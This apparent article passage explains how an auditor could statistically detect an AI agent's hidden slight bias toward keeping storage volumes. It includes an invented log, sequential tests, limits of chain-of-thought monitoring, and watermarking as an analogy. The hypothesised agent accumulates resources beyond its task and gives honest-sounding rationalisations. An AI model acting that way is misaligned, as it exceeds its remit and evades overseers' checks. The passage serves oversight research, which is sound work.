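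Recorded probabilities would be especially valuable because they would show the bias directly, for example as a probability of 0.52 for "keep". Without them, an auditor would have to estimate the bias from the share of volumes kept. In a 400-choice task, that share has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the bias itself. But Rahaman and colleagues compute these numbers from the probability the model assigns to the text of each action, and they don't claim that the results match the model's true choice probabilities. Their method also needs a complete list of possible actions. A web page with buttons provides one, but an agent at a command line can type anything. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists how best to log agents' actions as an open question in the field.

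Whether the task needs a volume is the hardest fact to record reliably, because someone has to judge it. Suppose a second model reads the log and labels each volume as needed or spare. If the agent's stated reasons lead it to wrongly label 16 of the 208 kept volumes as needed, the log will show 192 spare volumes kept and 192 deleted, which hides the bias. It would be safer to determine which volumes the task needs before the agent chooses, for instance from the job schedule.

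### An invented log

If the accumulation argument is right, each choice in the log will be defensible, and the agent will never write that it wants more storage. It will keep volumes slightly more often than the reference rate, and its holdings will grow faster than its needs. In the invented excerpt below, the agent starts with ten volumes and needs all of them. In each row it decides about one more volume, except at step 290, where it deletes the one it kept at step 203.

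| Step | Options, in order | Choice | Stated reason | Needed? | Held / needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Keep, delete | Keep | May help with a rollback | No | 11 / 10 |
| 140 | Keep, delete | Delete | Empty and unattached | No | 11 / 10 |
| 171 | Delete, keep | Keep | Logs are growing | No | 12 / 10 |
| 203 | Keep, delete | Keep | Tonight's backup uses it | Yes | 13 / 11 |
| 238 | Delete, keep | Delete | Duplicates another volume | No | 13 / 11 |
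| 266 | Keep, delete | Keep | Could be reused | No | 14 / 11 |
| 290 | Delete, keep | Delete | Instructions say to remove it after the backup | No | 13 / 10 |
| 315 | Keep, delete | Keep | Cheap to retain | No | 14 / 10 |

The auditor first drops steps 203 and 290, because the task determined both choices. In the six near-ties that remain, the agent chose to keep resources four times. An unbiased agent would have about a 34% chance of keeping them at least four times. If the auditor began with even odds between an agent that keeps resources in 52% of near-ties and one that keeps them in 50%, this excerpt would shift the odds to only about 1.08 to 1 in favor of the 52% agent.

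Holdings rose from 1.0 to 1.4 times what the work needed, only slightly above the 1.3 that an unbiased agent would have reached on average by keeping three of the six. A rising ratio is a good reason to have someone clean up, but it is evidence of bias only if it rises faster than it would with an unbiased agent.

### What the stated reasons are worth

The reasons in the table are all sensible, and the auditor can learn little about the bias from them. In an average task, the eight extra volumes look no different from the other 200, and the agent could give an honest-sounding reason for keeping any of them.

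Research supports some caution in relying on models' written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) names after-the-fact rationalisation as one cause of misleading reasoning, and reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models doing grade-school mathematics often gave the right answer after invalid steps, especially on harder problems, although the experiment put no pressure on them to hide anything.

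The agent's written reasoning can still help an auditor find the choices to count. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that such reasoning may help a monitor catch a behaviour without revealing what caused it. A line such as "this volume is unattached" shows that the agent noticed the volume, even if the reason that follows is wrong. Often, though, the auditor won't have access to the reasoning. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed only the agent's actions and hid its reasoning.

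### How many near-ties an auditor needs

Each near-tie provides about 2δ² nats of evidence, as derived earlier. If the auditor wants odds of 1/α to 1, the average number of near-ties required and the excess by that point are:

near-ties ≈ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

excess at detection ≈ ln(1/α) / (2δ)

The second formula is the first multiplied by δ. For odds of 1,000 to 1, ln(1/α) is 6.9 nats, which gives:

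| Bias (δ) | Near-ties | Excess at detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34,500 | 345 |
| 0.02 | 8,600 | 173 |
| 0.05 | 1,400 | 69 |
| 0.10 | 345 | 35 |

The server agent reaches 8,600 near-ties after about 22 tasks, and an agent with half its bias reaches 34,500 after about 86. These figures assume the agent releases nothing. If the server agent released a tenth of its volumes after each task, it would hold about 72 extra volumes at detection instead of 173. The auditor would still need the same number of choices, because the evidence comes from the choices whether or not the agent keeps the volumes.

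In the earlier password example, only about 160 choices are needed for the same odds, and by then the agent has about three extra passwords. So it makes sense to start with resources that a careful agent would almost never take.

### Testing while the agent runs

An auditor would probably want to check the log as it grows, but each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of 20 equal tasks has roughly a one-in-four chance of accusing an unbiased agent of bias at least once.

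Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, avoids this. The auditor keeps a running total of the evidence, adding 0.039 nats for each kept volume and subtracting 0.041 for each deleted one. If the total reaches 6.9, the auditor concludes that the agent is biased. An unbiased agent has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching that threshold, however long the log is or however often the auditor looks. A biased agent takes 8,600 choices on average to reach it, with a standard deviation of about 4,600. The auditor can also clear the agent if the total falls to −6.9, which takes an unbiased agent about as long.

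The test works poorly if the real bias is 0.01, halfway between the two hypotheses. The total then has no tendency to rise or fall, so it takes about 30,000 choices on average to reach a threshold. The auditor is about as likely to accuse the agent as to clear it.

Wald's test also responds slowly to a bias that starts late. After 10,000 unbiased choices, the total averages −8. If an update then gave the agent its bias, and the auditor had set no lower threshold, the total would need about 18,600 further choices to reach 6.9. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero:

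new total = max(0, old total + evidence from this choice)

With the same threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes on average about 7,400 choices after the bias starts. But the auditor loses Wald's guarantee, because every unbiased agent will eventually set off the alarm, on average after about 1.2 million choices, or 3,100 tasks. A single server agent would rarely set off a false alarm, but a company with a thousand agents, each doing one task a day, would get one about every three days.

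Testing many kinds of resource raises the threshold. If an auditor tests 50 kinds and still wants at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of any false alarm, each test must meet a standard 50 times stricter. The threshold becomes ln(50,000), or 10.8 nats, and each test needs about 13,500 near-ties instead of 8,600. That increase is fairly modest, but splitting the choices among 50 tests slows detection more. With eight near-ties per kind in each task, a single test would take about 1,700 tasks. Pooling all the kinds would be faster, but a bias towards disks could then cancel a bias against processes.

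### Correlated and miscounted choices

All of these tests assume independent choices and can give badly wrong results when choices are correlated. With the 0.01 correlation from the earlier menu example, an unbiased agent's total over 10,000 choices has a standard deviation of about 500 volumes. The agent would finish with at least 200 extra volumes in roughly a third of runs. An auditor who assumed independence would put the odds against such a result at about 3,000 to 1 and could wrongly conclude that the agent was biased.

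Brief feedback between choices does less harm than a cause that lasts the whole run. If each choice influenced the next as strongly as in Lee's tool-use runs, the auditor would need about 13,700 near-ties instead of 8,600. When a cause lasts the whole run, it is better to compare many runs, or to record the cause and adjust for it. For example, if the auditor knows which menu each run used and adjusts for it, the menu no longer adds to the spread.

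Decisions that aren't near-ties can also hide a real bias or make an unbiased agent look biased. Suppose half the decisions in the log depend on the task alone, and the right answer to those is "keep" half the time. The measured bias falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and the agent gains 345 extra volumes before detection instead of 173. Now suppose only a tenth of the decisions depend on the task alone, but the right answer to those is always "keep". An unbiased agent would then keep 55% of volumes, and an auditor who expected 50% would quickly find a bias of 0.05 that doesn't exist.

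### Text watermarks as a known bias

Text watermarks are a useful example of a hidden bias in near-ties because the bias is deliberate and its size is known. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential version. Before the model writes each token, software uses the previous token and a rule, which can be secret, to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green token.

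In the main example the amount is 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the model picks "grey" 88% of the time with the watermark. But if the red word was originally 1,000 times as likely as the green one, the model still picks the red word more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices between words that are about equally likely.

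Nobody can see the watermark in one word. Someone who knows the lists can detect it by counting:

z = (green tokens − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, g is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds its expected value. In one example, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a passage of 36 tokens should have had 9 green ones, but it had 28. That gives a z of about 7.3, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

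The server agent's 208 volumes out of 400 give a z of only 0.8 when g is one half. The watermark can be detected in much less text because its bias is much larger. With half the vocabulary on the green list, passages of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green ones, or 80%, which makes δ 0.30, fifteen times the server agent's. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of these passages with a threshold of z = 4. The server agent would need 10,000 choices, on average, to reach that threshold.

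Watermark designers have also faced the problem of correlated choices. If a text repeats "Barack Obama" many times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a detector can mistake human writing for a machine's. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence once. Likewise, an auditor should count a script that keeps 500 volumes as one choice, since the agent made one decision when it wrote the script. Even so, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test gave more false alarms in practice than its theory predicted.

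### Whether users notice

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published test of whether users notice a watermark in a chatbot's answers. Google DeepMind sent a random share of Gemini queries to a version of the chatbot with its SynthID-Text watermark and an equal share to a version without it. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five quality measures.

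Anthropic now uses a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses "low-stakes choices", such as whether to write "overcast" or "grey", and that short or factual passages offer few of them. The company says readers can't tell the difference, but gives no figures from its own testing. By November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

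The watermark results support the claim that people don't spot a bias in near-ties by looking at individual choices, but not the claim that administrators would overlook a pile of disks. The version of SynthID-Text in the Gemini test leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over its random seeds. It may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, so neither word becomes more common overall. A bias towards resources favours the option that brings more resources every time, so the total may show up on a bill.

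An and colleagues applied the idea to actions instead of words, which is closer to the server agent. Their method, SeqWM, uses a secret key and the agent's last three actions to pick a set of favoured next actions, then makes those more likely. They tested it with three small models on three agent benchmarks and detected the watermark in all nine combinations, which they attribute to many weak biases adding up along the trajectory. They found that an ordinary z-test isn't valid here, because an agent's actions depend on one another. Instead, they score the same log with 1,000 wrong keys and check whether the right key stands out, which works because any correlation in the log affects every key equally.

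### Searching without the list

Unlike someone checking for a watermark with the secret key, the auditor has no list of the options the agent favours and has to guess. "Options that leave it with more resources" is only one guess, and even a correct guess leaves a problem. Watermarking software uses the key to pick green words at random, so nothing else should favour them. Options that gain resources may also come first in menus, have gentler names or be the default, and scoring the log with random lists wouldn't remove those effects.

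Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, shows how hard it can be to detect a hidden bias in a model's choices. Anthropic had said that Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, and he tried to detect the watermark without the key. The published test asks a model to copy a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruit. If changing the digits consistently changes the choice, the model may have a watermark. He found nothing with ten versions of the test.

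Some of his attempts to improve the test produced false alarms. When the instructions named a digit, a model with no watermark tended to pair certain fruits with certain digits. Another redesign worked perfectly on a small open model but then flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time.

In his final test, changing the last digit of a 40-digit number moved Fable's choice probabilities over a range of 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two related Claude models. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused requests with some digits more than twice as often as those with others. That broke a rule he had set beforehand, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. An unwatermarked Qwen model also had a wide range, at 59 points. Anthropic later added watermarks to the two related Claude models, and one of them then showed a similar shift without refusing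 any requests, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation for Fable's shift.

An auditor of an agent's resource choices would have the same trouble telling a hidden bias from natural preferences that look like it, and the developer would not have told the auditor that a bias exists. The best comparison would be a related model without the bias, but nobody could be sure that a related model lacked it.

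Rahaman and colleagues' work on forgery gives some reason to think that an observer could, in principle, learn a constant bias towards resources from enough logs. They let an attacker study 200 watermarked agent logs without the key, then rewrite 50 ordinary logs to look watermarked. Of the 50 forgeries, 41 passed when the watermark favoured the same actions in the same kind of situation, but only one passed when the preferences changed with every session. A constant bias towards resources is like the first kind of watermark. However, the attacker also had the agent's unwatermarked logs with their action probabilities, which is like knowing the reference rate in advance.

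### Innocent explanations

If the auditor's total passes 6.9, 52% is much more likely than 50%, but the total doesn't explain the difference. The most useful check is to replay decisions. The auditor restores the record as it stood just before a choice, changes one thing, and lets the agent choose again in a disposable copy of the environment. This produces evidence faster than waiting for new tasks and leaves no extra volumes behind. The auditor should replay many different decisions, because 10,000 replays of one choice measure only that choice. Replays miss any feedback in which keeping one volume leads the agent to keep another.

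To test for order effects, the auditor swaps the options. In the earlier menu example, this would show a ten-point difference between the two orders, but the average would still be 52%, so the two points above 50% need another explanation.

**Tool defaults.** If a shutdown command keeps volumes by default, the auditor can replay the shutdown with a command that deletes them by default. An agent that never thinks about storage will then leave no volumes behind. Suppose instead that the agent overrides the first default to delete 2% of volumes, and overrides the second to keep 6%. It keeps 98% in one version and 6% in the other, for an average of 52%. An agent that overrode both defaults equally often would average 50%.

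Keeping spare capacity can be sensible, and later log entries show how often the agent used what it kept. If one volume in a hundred prevents an outage that would cost $500, keeping a volume is worth $5 on average. At $4 a month, that justifies storing it for one month but not for a year. An agent that responds to these costs should keep fewer volumes when the price rises. The useless-resource and last-step tests described earlier show what it does when keeping a resource has no benefit.

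**User instructions.** A line such as "avoid destructive actions" could easily add two points. The auditor can remove the line and replay the choice, but has to find the line first. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), automated log analysis found cases where instructions from two of these sources conflicted. The search should also cover stored notes about the user.

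**Model updates.** If the rate of keeping volumes jumps on a particular date, the auditor can replay the same decisions on the old and new versions. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) provides a sequential test for this comparison. It limits false alarms however often the auditor checks, and it lets the auditor set a tolerance so that a small shift, such as half a point, doesn't count. A change of version would explain when the bias appeared, but the new version could still have a real preference for resources. The model's name isn't enough to identify the version, because a model can change while its name stays the same, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did when they gained watermarks between September and November 2026.

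The watermark could conceivably cause a bias. Desyatirikov explains that SynthID-Text with fixed keys always favours the same candidates after the same few tokens. If an agent wrote an identical line before every storage decision, the watermark might push each near-tie towards "keep" for reasons unrelated to storage. The method normally leaves a repeated sequence unmarked within one response, but the effect could recur across responses. This is conjecture, and Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where the output has to be exact, which may rule out many commands. An auditor could test for the bias by rewording the line before the choice, since each new wording should be about as likely to favour "delete" as "keep".
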